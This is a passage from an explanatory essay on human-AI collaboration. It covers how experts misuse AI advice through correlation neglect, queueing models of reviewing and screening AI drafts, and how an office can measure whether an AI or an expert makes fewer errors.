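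The case for a deliberately unreliable AI is weaker than it looks from the table. In the hiring example, the company gets 80 with no AI, because the manager then always finds her favorite. Adding a weak AI lowers that figure, and the company doesn't get back to 80 until the AI is 75% reliable. The company should therefore use either the best AI it can get or none. A different effort cost could change this, but Athey and colleagues offer no data on how workers' effort responds to the AI.

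### How well do people hand work over?

The models assume the worker knows how good she is. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how people and an AI divide classification tasks between them. The AI was better than the people on average. The two together did better than the AI alone when the AI decided which cases to pass to a person, but not when people decided which cases to pass to the AI.

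The 2019 working paper *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* suggests that people delegate badly to an AI because they don't know their own abilities well. According to the paper, dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the problem, because participants tried hard to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them. When the AI delegated to people, it gained even from partners who were bad at the task.

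A worker who can't tell which cases she will get wrong hands cases to the AI more or less at random. The resulting accuracy is an average of hers and the AI's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The targeted bonus in Holstein and colleagues' experiment did lead people to choose better, but it also showed them which cases to keep.

In these experiments, the person and the AI were given much the same information, so the results are weaker evidence about workers who know something the AI doesn't.

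### When the worker knows something the coordinator doesn't

The coordinator should assign the mode when workers gain from finishing quickly and lose little from errors, when they overestimate the AI, or when they can't judge their own accuracy. The coordinator also needs to know roughly which cases are hard for the AI and which workers are good at checking. The assignment has to be enforceable, since a lawyer told to draft by hand can still paste the question into a chatbot. If the coordinator can see how she worked, a small payment may be enough to get her to work the way the coordinator wants. The slow worker who submitted the AI's answers unread gained only 0.1 by doing so, while the coordinator lost 2.15.

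Letting the worker choose is better when she has useful information that isn't in the file and has roughly the same goals as the coordinator. Athey and colleagues mention a truck driver who can handle unusual roadworks and a hiring manager who notices things about an applicant that aren't on the CV.

The benefits office example can show how much such knowledge can help. The AI makes 25 errors on the office's 250 medium applications. Suppose 50 of the applicants have told the expert something that isn't in their files, and the AI errs on 40% of those 50 applications and 2.5% of the other 200. (These figures are invented too.) All 250 look alike to the coordinator, and the budget covers 50 expert decisions.

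| Who picks the 50 files | Errors prevented |
|---|---|
| Coordinator, at random | 3 |
| Expert, using what she knows | 18 |
| Expert, picking the quickest files from the other 200 | −0.75 |

If the expert picks the quickest files, she adds errors, because the AI is more accurate than she is on those. But she needs to use her knowledge for only a fifth of her picks to do as well as the coordinator choosing at random, so the office can tolerate a good deal of self-interest when her knowledge is this valuable.

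The office could also combine the two methods by assigning most files by rule and letting the expert claim 50 that she thinks the AI will get wrong. Since the AI has already answered every file, the office can compare her decisions with the AI's. In this example, they would differ on about 20 of the 50 files if she had used her knowledge to choose them, and on about three if she had picked the quickest files. Disagreement doesn't prove that she was right, so the office would still have to investigate some of the disputed files.

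## When does showing people the AI's answer make their decisions worse?

A reviewer can misuse the AI's answer even if she reads every file carefully. Suppose a blood test makes a doctor suspect a rare disease, and an AI then flags the same patient. The flag should make her much more confident if the AI relied on different evidence. But if it relied on the same blood test, she has learned nothing new from the flag and may still take it as confirmation.

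*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and colleagues at MIT and Northwestern University, models this mistake. Its decision-maker wants the right answer, not less work or a bonus, and knows how reliable the AI is, but she combines its answer with her own information in the wrong way.

### Counting one blood test twice

The paper gives an example in which the doctor and the AI use different evidence. One patient in 1,000 has the disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%, because healthy patients are so common that most flags are false alarms. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%.

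We can extend the example with invented details. The doctor treats a patient if she thinks the chance of disease is above 50%, and 100 of her 100,000 patients are ill. A wrong decision means treating a healthy patient or failing to treat an ill one.

| What the doctor sees | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own flag only | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Her flag and an AI flag based on different evidence | 49 | 10 | 61 |
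| Her flag and an AI flag based on the same test | 70 | 999 | 1,029 |

In the last row, both flags always appear together, so the true chance of disease is still 6.5%. The doctor thinks it is 83% and treats everyone with two flags. The two AIs are equally accurate, but one prevents 39 wrong decisions and the other causes 929.

Economists call her mistake correlation neglect, which means treating two reports as independent when they share evidence.

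### What the AI adds and what misuse takes away

The model measures a signal's value by how much it would reduce losses, if used perfectly, compared with the best decision made without information. Here, that decision is to treat nobody. Neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's flag has any value on its own, because with only one of them the best decision is still to treat nobody.

To decide whether to show her the AI's answer, the coordinator needs its marginal value, which is how much it adds to what she already knows:

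marginal value = value of both signals together − value of the human's signal.

In the table, the AI's marginal value is 39 wrong decisions prevented if it uses different evidence, and zero if it uses the same test. The paper proves that the marginal value of an AI's signal can be any multiple of the signal's value alone, from zero upward. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't show that an AI will help a particular expert.

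The behavioural penalty is the extra loss from using the signals imperfectly. Theorem 1 combines the two:

loss without the AI − loss with the AI = marginal value − behavioural penalty.

Showing people the AI's answer makes their decisions worse exactly when the penalty exceeds the marginal value, as in the last row of the table, where the marginal value is zero and the penalty is 929.

If the penalty is defined as whatever she loses compared with perfect use, the equation is true by subtraction. The theorem also shows that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, the penalty equals the average distance between her decisions and the ideal ones. The equation therefore holds regardless of why her decisions differ from the ideal ones, including when she trusts the AI too much or too little.

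*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person whose only mistake is giving the AI's answer too little weight still benefits from seeing it, because her judgment moves in the right direction, though not far enough. If she overlooks that she and the AI rely on some of the same evidence, her judgment can move in the wrong direction. The radiologists in the paper's experiment made both mistakes.

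### Do people really double count?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this by paying people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each gave an equally reliable estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

One group saw those four numbers. Another group saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of 12 and each of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. The participants knew how the computers had produced these numbers and could have worked backwards to the originals. If they simply averaged what they saw, they would get 9.88, because the 12 was in all four numbers. (The true answer in that round was 10, so the mistake would have helped by luck. Over the whole experiment it lowered people's earnings.)

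The median participant in the second group scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 (the best guess) to 1 (full double counting). Enke and Zimmermann report a similar median, 0.65, when participants could earn about twice as much. Paying a reviewer more may therefore get her to read more closely without stopping her from counting the same evidence twice.

Simplifying the task worked much better. When participants had only two numbers to combine, the median score fell to zero. Most people also answered correctly when they saw the overlapping and separate versions together, which drew their attention to the repeated number. A doctor with one AI also has only two opinions to combine, so she may do better than 0.68. But the participants knew exactly which evidence the reports shared, and a doctor often doesn't know what an AI's answer is based on.

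### Measuring the overlap

Real experts and AI systems usually have some but not all of their evidence in common. In the model, information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the expert already has. If the AI relies on 100 equally informative pieces of evidence and the expert already knows 60 of them, the overlap is 60%.

Suppose the expert has to estimate a quantity, such as an applicant's monthly income. The model describes what each party knows by its precision, which is proportional to the number of pieces of evidence:

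- τ₀ is the precision of background knowledge, such as what applicants typically earn.
- τ_H is the precision of the expert's own evidence.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence, which rises as the AI improves.

The expert's average squared error when she works alone is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The AI's is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). If the expert sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent of her own, her average squared error is

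1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error there would be if the two shared no evidence. The second is the additional error from sharing evidence, and it grows with λτ_A, the amount they share.

In an invented example, an expert has 100 pieces of evidence, and background knowledge is worth another 100. Three AI systems also have 100 pieces each, so they are exactly as accurate as she is, and they differ only in how many of those pieces she already has. If her error when working alone is set to 100, it falls to 78 with the AI that has a 25% overlap and to 93 with the one at 60%, but rises to 107 with the one at 90%. A coordinator who compared the three systems by their accuracy would see no difference between them.

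Overlap, the share of the AI's information that the expert already has, should stay roughly constant as the AI improves, provided that the AI keeps drawing at random on the same kinds of records. If the expert knows a quarter of what is in those records, she will already know about a quarter of anything new the AI learns from them. The overlap can change if the AI gets a new source of data or the expert changes what she looks at.

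### Three patterns as the AI improves

The table continues the income example and shows which arrangement has the lowest error in the model as the AI gets better and the overlap stays fixed. Scores are average squared errors, so lower is better, and the expert alone always scores 100. The "ideal use" column gives the expert's score with the AI if she corrected for the overlap as well as the AI's estimate allows.

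| Overlap | AI's pieces of evidence | AI alone | Expert with AI, double counting | Expert with AI, ideal use | Best if she double counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 142.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | Expert with AI |
| 25% | 280 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 51.2 | AI alone |
| 60% | 20 | 166.7 | 100.8 | 98.3 | Expert alone |
| 60% | 100 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 88.9 | Expert with AI |
| 60% | 150 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 79.3 | AI alone |
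| 90% | 50 | 133.3 | 108.8 | 99.6 | Expert alone |
| 90% | 110 | 95.2 | 105.7 | 95.2 | AI alone |

**When overlap is low (below 50%)**, even a weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the expert. At first, the expert with the AI does better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Once the AI is good enough, double counting the shared evidence reduces her accuracy more than her own evidence improves it, and the AI should decide alone. At 25% overlap, this happens when the AI has about 256 pieces of evidence.

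**Intermediate overlap.** A weak AI now makes the expert worse, so the coordinator should hide its answer and let her decide alone. The AI starts to help only when its precision exceeds

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1).

At 60% overlap, the break-even point is 40 pieces. With 20 pieces, the AI's estimate adds 1.7 points, but the expert loses 2.5 by misusing it, so she does 0.8 points worse than she would without it. Above 40 pieces the estimate helps her, and above about 121 the AI does better without her.

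When overlap is high, showing the expert the AI's answer is never the best choice. She should decide alone until the AI is as accurate as she is, and then the AI should decide instead.

Proposition 5 gives the exact point at which automation wins. The AI alone is more accurate than the double-counting expert who sees its answer if and only if its precision exceeds

τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.

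This threshold falls as the overlap rises. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is

λ̄ = ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

which is 75% in the example. Below λ̄, the AI alone is the best of the three arrangements only above τ_auto, which is higher than the expert's own precision, τ_H. So an AI that merely matches her shouldn't replace her, because she still does better with its help. Above λ̄, the AI alone is best as soon as its precision exceeds τ_H, and complementarity never occurs.

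### How much harm, and how often?

In the income example, a weak AI does little damage. The error formula implies that double counting can raise the expert's average squared error by at most an eighth compared with having no AI, whatever the overlap. In the disease example, double counting raised the number of wrong decisions tenfold. The doctor was wrongly confident about an unusual event, and that changed her decision about whether to treat, whereas an income estimate only shifts a little.

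Double-counting evidence does less harm to a yes-or-no decision when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up by the same team. If the AI has exactly the same evidence as the worker, counting it twice makes her too confident but doesn't change her answer. In this case, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone only at 100% overlap. At 90%, the worker with the AI still does best when the AI has between 80% and 107% as much evidence as she does. The earlier formula also gives a λ̄ of 100% when there is no background knowledge (τ₀ = 0). The third pattern therefore requires background knowledge that the expert wrongly overrides, such as the fact that the disease is rare.

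Kong and colleagues also let the worker discount the AI's evidence by a factor β, where 1 means that she doesn't discount it at all. If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak AI can harm her only when

λ > 1 − β/2.

If the expert doesn't discount the AI's answer, seeing it makes her decisions worse only if the overlap is above 50%. If she gives the AI half weight, the overlap must be above 75%. Distrust can therefore protect her from a weak AI that mostly repeats what she knows, but it also makes her underuse a strong AI's advice, so the AI alone outperforms her sooner.

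The estimates of these quantities come from ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two older language models. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't show how far they allowed for it. People also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that weight, even if they had ignored the overlap, a weak AI would have made their answers worse only if the overlap had reached about 86%.

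Given these results, double counting is unlikely to be a problem for people answering quiz questions with a chatbot. It is more plausible when the expert and the AI look at the same X-ray or application form. An office could estimate the overlap between its expert and its AI from cases where it has the correct answer and the answer each gave without seeing the other's.

If the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with the expert's, the coordinator can look for an AI trained to predict what the expert misses. It could also redesign the display to separate new evidence from evidence she already has. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, find that someone unsure how good each source is can still guarantee a gain if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, so that one tends to err high when the other errs low.

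### Is automation unavoidable?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* concludes that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, if people don't get better at using it. That condition matters because an expert who perfectly combined the AI's answer with her own evidence would always add something, as long as she had some evidence that the AI lacked. In the table, the ideal-use column is never worse than the AI alone. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that at least some people can learn to allow for shared evidence once someone points it out.

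The conclusion also requires that the AI can learn enough of what the expert knows. According to the error formulas, the AI alone can do better than the double-counting expert only if it has more than half of her evidence. Suppose the AI can read 200 pieces of evidence, including 50 of the expert's 100, and she gets her other 50 from talking to the applicant. Even after reading all 200, the AI alone scores 66.7, while the expert with the AI scores 62.5. Automation would become the best choice only if the AI could also learn from the conversations, perhaps through transcripts.

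The case for keeping the expert is weaker than it looks, though, because the model leaves out the cost of her time, and few offices would pay for a full expert review that adds so little. With 60% overlap and 150 pieces of evidence, the AI alone scores 80.0, and an expert who used it perfectly would score 79.3. With 90% overlap and 110 pieces, the two scores are the same to one decimal place.

Suppose that the expert charges $10 a case and each point of error costs the office $1. At 25% overlap, the AI should take over once it has this much evidence:

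| How the expert uses the AI | Her time is free | She charges $10 a case |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | 256 pieces | About 154 pieces |
| Ideal use | Never, while she knows something the AI doesn't | About 162 pieces |

If her time is free, learning to use the AI perfectly saves her role indefinitely. If she charges $10, it only delays automation from about 154 pieces to 162. In this example, the office's choice depends far more on what she charges than on whether she double counts. Training her would still be worthwhile before automation, since it would improve every case she handled.

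These thresholds apply when the coordinator uses one arrangement for all cases. Agarwal and colleagues also let it choose an arrangement for each case after seeing the AI's prediction. It picks the one with the lowest combined cost of wages and errors, as the benefits office did when it had unlimited money.

If a person used the AI's predictions perfectly, the coordinator would automate the cases on which the AI was confident and send her the rest, always with the AI's prediction, because showing it adds no expense and can't make her decisions worse. If she makes mistakes in combining the prediction with her own information, some cases should go to her without the prediction. If each case sent to her cost money, she would still keep those on which the AI was least certain, provided that she had useful information about them, but she would lose more of them as the AI improved.

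## What if the scarce resource is reviewers' time and cases wait in a queue?

The coordinator can save a dollar on one case and spend it on another, but it can't store reviewers' time for later. When no case is waiting, that time goes to waste, and when ten are waiting, each minute spent on one delays the other nine. So if the budget is in hours, the coordinator has to consider when cases arrive as well as how many there are.

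Suppose the benefits office's reviewers work as one team, take one file at a time and clear 12 an hour on average. Applications arrive at random moments. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is

1 / (files cleared per hour − files arriving per hour).

If 8 files arrive each hour, the average delay is 15 minutes. If an AI tool makes applying easier and arrivals rise by 38%, to 11 an hour, the average delay quadruples to an hour. The team is still idle for an average of five minutes an hour, but only when no files are waiting. When several files arrive together, the team now takes much longer to catch up.

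Careful reading also adds more delay when files arrive faster. If each review takes 20 seconds longer, the team clears 11.25 files an hour. This adds about three and a half minutes to the average delay when 8 files arrive an hour, but three hours when 11 arrive. If each review takes 30 seconds longer, the team clears fewer than 11 files an hour, so with 11 arrivals an hour the backlog grows without limit. The shadow price of a reviewer's minute therefore changes with the length of the queue.

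The coordinator can shorten the queue by automating the easy files, which make up 60% of the total in the office's example. Reviewers would then receive 4.4 files an hour instead of 11. If those files still took five minutes each on average, the delay would drop from an hour to about eight minutes. However, about one in every 200 easy files would contain an error that a reviewer would have caught.

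### Why can faster work make the queue longer?

Delays also depend on how much the work varies from file to file. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay with 11 arrivals an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. A formula from the 1930s, named after Pollaczek and Khinchine, gives the average wait before work on a file begins:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per file.

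Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy. The term c² measures how much the time per file varies, and it is 0 when every file takes equally long and 1 in the simplest model.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this formula to compare working by hand with reviewing AI drafts. In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, but in 15% of tasks they miss an error, and the rework takes more than two hours on average. Tasks done with AI average 0.85 hours, which is less than by hand, but the time varies far more (c² = 1.25).

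Their formula gives these waits before work begins:

| Tasks arriving per hour | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, AI saves work on the average task but lengthens the wait, because a task that needs heavy rework holds up everything behind it. Above that rate, the team is close to overload, and the time saved matters more than the variation in time per task. Bartolucci and Vivo call the gap between faster tasks and longer waits the variance wedge.

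The wedge looks less serious if the coordinator counts time spent on the task as well as the wait. On that measure, the AI route in this illustration is slower only between about 0.48 and 0.67 arrivals an hour, and by little more than a minute. The wedge would be larger only if the time saving were smaller or the rework more severe.

If all tasks are alike, dividing them between the two routes doesn't shorten the wait. Whenever moving some tasks to AI helps, moving all of them helps more. (The office's budget plan mixed modes because its files differed.) If the team can't keep up by hand, however, AI may be the only way to stop the backlog growing. With 1.1 tasks arriving each hour, the team in the illustration would have to send at least 61% of them through AI. This works only if

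review time + (chance of a missed error × average rework time) < time by hand.

A fast draft doesn't help if people spend the time they saved on checking and repairing it.

### How long should a reviewer spend on each draft?

Bartolucci and Vivo next let the reviewer vary her effort. A glance at the draft tells her the probability π that it contains an error. She chooses a review time r to minimise

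θ × r + K × π × e^(−κr).

The congestion cost θ is what an hour of her time costs the cases waiting behind this one. K is the loss from a missed error, and κ is how quickly reviewing reduces the risk. She keeps reading until a little more time would cost as much in delay as it would save in errors, which gives

r = (1/κ) × log(κKπ/θ),

or no review if the result is negative. She therefore reviews a draft only if its error risk is above the threshold

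π* = θ / (κK).

The threshold π* doubles if the congestion cost doubles, and halves if either the cost of a missed error or the effectiveness of review doubles. As in Lijo's model of checking, the reviewer spends longer on riskier drafts and stops once the remaining risk has fallen to a set level, which here is π*. Drafts below the threshold go out unread, so the rule switches between human review and full automation as the queue changes.

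The congestion cost in turn depends on how she reviews:

θ = cost of an hour's wait × arrivals per hour × extra wait per extra hour of work on the average draft.

Longer reviews add to the queue and raise θ, which leads the reviewer to shorten them. More errors then get through and return as rework. In equilibrium, the reviewer's response to θ produces that same θ. There may be several such values, and Bartolucci and Vivo report the one with the least congestion.

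In their main numerical example, arrivals stay at 0.75 drafts an hour while risky drafts become more common. The last two rows below apply the formula for r to drafts with a given risk.

| | Fewer risky drafts | More risky drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion cost, θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Review threshold, π* | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Average wait | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Review of a draft with a 30% error risk | 31 minutes | None |
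| Review of a draft with a 60% error risk | 52 minutes | 18 minutes |

The threshold triples just when there are more errors to find. At the lower threshold, the benefits office would review only its hard files, on which the AI errs 30% of the time, and at the higher one it would review nothing. In the workload game, a bigger pile made the reviewer less careful because reading tired her. Here she reads less because other cases are waiting, even though she isn't tired and counts the full loss from a missed error.

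The rule probably overstates how much she should cut back. It keeps K fixed as the queue grows, although part of the loss from a missed error is rework, and an hour of rework delays other cases just as an hour of review does. If K covers only the other losses and each missed error also takes 1.5 hours to repair, as in the example, the threshold becomes

θ / (κ × (K + 1.5θ)).

At a congestion cost of 1.316, that is about 17% instead of 33%. The threshold still rises with congestion, but more slowly.

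The model's figures are assumptions, but patent offices provide some evidence that people check less when they have less time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of examiners who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Should a second AI screen the drafts first?

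An office short of reviewers could have one AI reject another AI's bad drafts before people see them. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model this as a network of queues. AI workers produce drafts, and a coordinator sends each one either to an AI screener or straight to a person. Drafts that the screener accepts also go to a person, and drafts rejected by either return to the AI workers. In this model, people never make mistakes and must approve every draft before it goes out, so the coordinator chooses only whether to screen a draft first. The goal is to get as many drafts approved as possible.

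In their main example, 30% of drafts are wrong. The screener rejects 10% of the correct drafts and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Screening raises the share of correct drafts among those that reach people from 70% to 91%, so each reviewer approves more. But the screener sends some correct drafts back, and redoing them takes up AI capacity.

In each period the AI workers can produce 100 drafts, the screener can check 90 and each person can review 10. The formulas give these results, assuming that there is always more work waiting:

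| Human reviewers | Best share to screen | Approved under the best plan | Always screen | Never screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 45.7 | 45.7 | 35.0 |
| 7 | 92% | 62.2 | 56.7 | 49.0 |
| 9 | 32% | 67.7 | 56.7 | 63.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 70.0 | 56.7 | 70.0 |

With up to about six reviewers, the reviewers are the bottleneck and the coordinator should screen every draft. Between six and seven, the screener is at capacity and the remaining drafts go straight to reviewers. Between seven and ten, the AI workers are the bottleneck, and the coordinator should leave the screener partly idle because each good draft it rejects takes the place of a new one. With ten or more, the reviewers can handle every draft and screening only wastes work.

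Mixing types of case can raise the number approved when the screener is strict on one type and lenient on the other. In Lin and Zhang's example, the screener rejects 15% of correct drafts and accepts 10% of wrong ones on the strict type, and rejects 5% and accepts 40% on the lenient type. If people are scarce, the strict type should get the screener's time first, because 95% of its accepted drafts are correct, compared with 85% for the lenient type. If the AI workers are scarce, the lenient type should come first, because 16% of its rejected drafts are correct, compared with 28% for the strict type.

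In between, the coordinator should screen some of each type. Suppose the AI workers can produce 200 drafts a period, the screener can check 180 and people can review 150, with plenty of both types waiting. In the model, screening only the strict type gets 126.0 drafts approved, and screening only the lenient type gets 125.8. Screening about 71 strict and 109 lenient drafts gets 128.8, which is only about 2% more. The mix removes enough drafts to avoid overloading reviewers while sending back fewer good ones.

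Lin and Zhang turn the calculation into a policy with two rules. The coordinator screens each type of draft with a fixed probability and limits how many cases of each type the AI workers handle at once. In simulations of 20 randomly generated workplaces, the policy came within 0.69% of the theoretical maximum on average, and within 0.1% when the workplaces were ten times larger.

They also compared the new policy with always screening and never screening. In a workplace with twice the AI capacity of the one in the table, always screening led to fewer approved drafts than the new policy once there were about 13 reviewers. Never screening did badly with fewer than 10 reviewers but caught up when there were plenty. With 14 reviewers, queues kept growing under both alternatives but stayed short under the new policy. Neither alternative limited how many cases the AI workers took on, so the growing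 queues can't be attributed to the screening choices alone. A version of the policy with the best screening shares but no limit led to as many approved drafts as the full policy, and its queues grew too.

### What if a better AI brings in more cases?

Both queueing models treat the arrival rate as given, but a better AI may raise it by making applications easier to write. Naito argues that total harm can then rise even as each decision becomes more accurate. If the number of applications to a review agency triples and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, because 3 × ½ = 1.5.

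In the benefits office, 1,000 applications with a 10% error rate produce 100 errors, and 3,000 with a 5% rate produce 150. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the increase in uncorrected errors is larger. Suppose the reviewers can check 600 randomly chosen files and catch half of the errors in them. They catch 30 errors before the change, leaving 70, and 15 afterwards, leaving 135.

The argument depends on the number of cases growing by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If the error rate halves, the number of cases has to more than double. Naito reports that patent filings in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. That figure covers only one month and doesn't show how examiners' error rates changed. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of preprints by 24% to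 89%, which would not outweigh a halved error rate.

Counting only errors also leaves out the benefit of the extra decisions. In the office's example, before any review, the AI makes 2,850 correct decisions instead of 900, and each applicant is half as likely to get a wrong decision. Naito replies that where errors do severe or irreversible harm, society's tolerance depends on the total number of serious failures. This argument is more persuasive for unsafe drugs than for small benefit payments.

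Naito also argues that hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year. Thorough review requires

number of cases × review time per case ≤ reviewers' available time.

If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time delays a shortage of reviewers' time by 2.6 years. If the reviewing workforce can also grow by 30% a year, the shortage never occurs. Naito's earlier preprint, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), reached the stronger conclusion that the autonomous use of AI will shrink in high-stakes fields as the technology improves. It assumed that AI output keeps growing past a fixed limit on human review capacity.

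*Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping reviewers' hours, limiting how many cases each person may submit and making unusually long submissions more costly to file. A cap on hours protects the time available for each review, but the backlog still grows if too many cases get in. In simulations with assumed growth rates, combining submission limits with extra costs for long filings delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. That advantage disappeared in most simulations if applicants learned to get around the length rules within about six years. A journal can impose such limits more easily than a benefits office, where most families file only one claim and may have a legal right to a prompt answer.

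## How can the coordinator find out whether the AI or the expert is better?

The budget plan, the review game and the queueing rules all use error rates, which an office that has just bought an AI system doesn't know. The office can establish the right answers for a sample of cases and count the AI's and the expert's mistakes, but it needs a very large sample to detect a small difference between them.

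### How many cases does a comparison take?

Suppose the office checks n decisions by the AI and n by the expert. By chance, the error rates in the samples will differ somewhat from the true rates p and h. The typical size of this chance variation in the difference between them, called the standard error, is

√((p(1 − p) + h(1 − h)) / n).

By convention, researchers accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no true difference. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

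n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + h(1 − h)) / (p − h)².

If the AI errs on 5% of cases and the expert on 4%, that is 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700. The table assumes each check costs $10, the price of an expert decision.

| AI error rate | Expert error rate | Checked cases on each side | Cost of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 280 | $5,600 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 | about $135,000 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | about $23,000 |

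The $135,000 would use up the office's whole budget for 45 days. Halving the gap between the AI and the expert roughly quadruples the sample needed to tell which is better, so the comparison is most expensive when the two are almost equally good.

If the AI and the expert decide the same files and each file has only two possible answers, the office needs to check only the files on which they disagree. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those files don't affect which of them makes more errors. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 580 of 6,700 files. The expert still has to decide all 6,700 without seeing the AI's answers, which takes more than 22 days at 300 decisions a day.

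The coordinator can often decide whether to automate without knowing which is better. When an error cost $200 and the budget was unlimited, the office did best to automate whenever the AI's error rate was below about 7%. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 7% requires checking about 1,170 of the AI's answers and none of the expert's.

Splitting the files by difficulty can also help. With the error rates from the budget plan, the office needs about 660 checks each on the AI and the expert to show that the AI is worse overall. With about 730, it can compare them separately on easy, medium and hard files, as the plan requires.

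### When the office sees only some outcomes

These calculations assume that the office can find out the right answer for any case it samples. In everyday work, it learns only some outcomes. A family that the office wrongly refuses may appeal, but one that it wrongly pays has no reason to complain. Under the budget plan, nobody looks at the 600 easy files, so the office wouldn't notice if the AI got worse at them.

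A decision maker in this position may never learn whether the machine is better, as de Véricourt and Gurkan showed in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their model, a doctor decides which patients need a biopsy, with advice from a machine that may be better or worse than she is. She does what seems best for each patient, given how far she trusts the machine. She learns whether the machine was right only if she orders a biopsy. If she sends the patient home, her opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

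In an invented example, one patient in five is ill, and a doctor judges 80% of both ill and healthy patients correctly. A machine judges either 90% or 70% of each group correctly, but the doctor doesn't know which. She orders a biopsy when she thinks the chance of illness is at least 20%. With these figures, she follows the machine if she thinks it is more likely than not to be more accurate than she is, and otherwise follows her own opinion. Suppose the machine is better, and she follows it for 100 patients.

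| Machine's advice | Patients | Does she learn the outcome? | Effect of each known outcome on the odds that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, patient ill | 18 | Yes | Multiplies them by 1.29 |
| Biopsy, patient healthy | 8 | Yes | Divides them by 3 |
| No biopsy, patient healthy | 72 | No | Would multiply them by 1.29 |
| No biopsy, patient ill | 2 | No | Would divide them by 3 |

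The 26 outcomes the coordinator sees would cut the odds that the machine is better by a factor of about 70, while all 100 would have raised them more than 100,000-fold. This is because the machine's main strength is recognising healthy patients, and she never sees the evidence for it.

As her trust falls, she goes back to her own judgment. She then orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine would have sent home, and many of them turn out to be healthy. Her trust recovers, she follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief swings forever if illness is rare enough, here at most about 33% of patients. If it is more common, she eventually learns that the machine is better.

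With these accuracies, a machine that is worse than the doctor can permanently win her trust if more than about 65% of patients are ill, because most of the patients it flags really are ill. Whether this happens depends partly on luck in the early cases. The same kinds of failure occur if she always gives her own opinion some extra weight. A doctor who keeps overruling a good machine is therefore not necessarily prejudiced against it, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* stresses in its account of the research.

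The result depends on her ignoring how often the machine recommends a biopsy. In the example, the better machine recommends biopsies for 26% of patients and the worse one for 38%, so she could tell them apart by counting recommendations if she knew how common the illness was. She can also learn whether the machine is better than she is by deciding alone and recording what it would have advised. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that this works even though she sees outcomes only for the patients she chooses to biopsy. Following the machine every time doesn't work, because if illness is rare, she ends up convinced that even a better machine is worse.

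The benefits office could run its AI silently in the same way before relying on it. Afterwards, it would need to check a random sample of all its files, including those it would normally automate.

### Reviewers who copy and experts who err

If an office estimates the AI's error rate from the share of answers that reviewers change, it will miss every error the reviewers let through. A reviewer who copies the AI's answers therefore makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

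Measuring the AI's error rate by how often a reviewer changes its answers also exaggerates the AI's improvement. If the true error rate is p, the reviewer paid $5 per correct answer catches a fraction 5p of the errors, so she changes 5p² of the answers. When the true error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the measured rate falls from 5% to 1.25%. The office can correct for this by using sentinel tasks to measure the catch rate. It can also have experts decide a random sample before they see the AI's answers.

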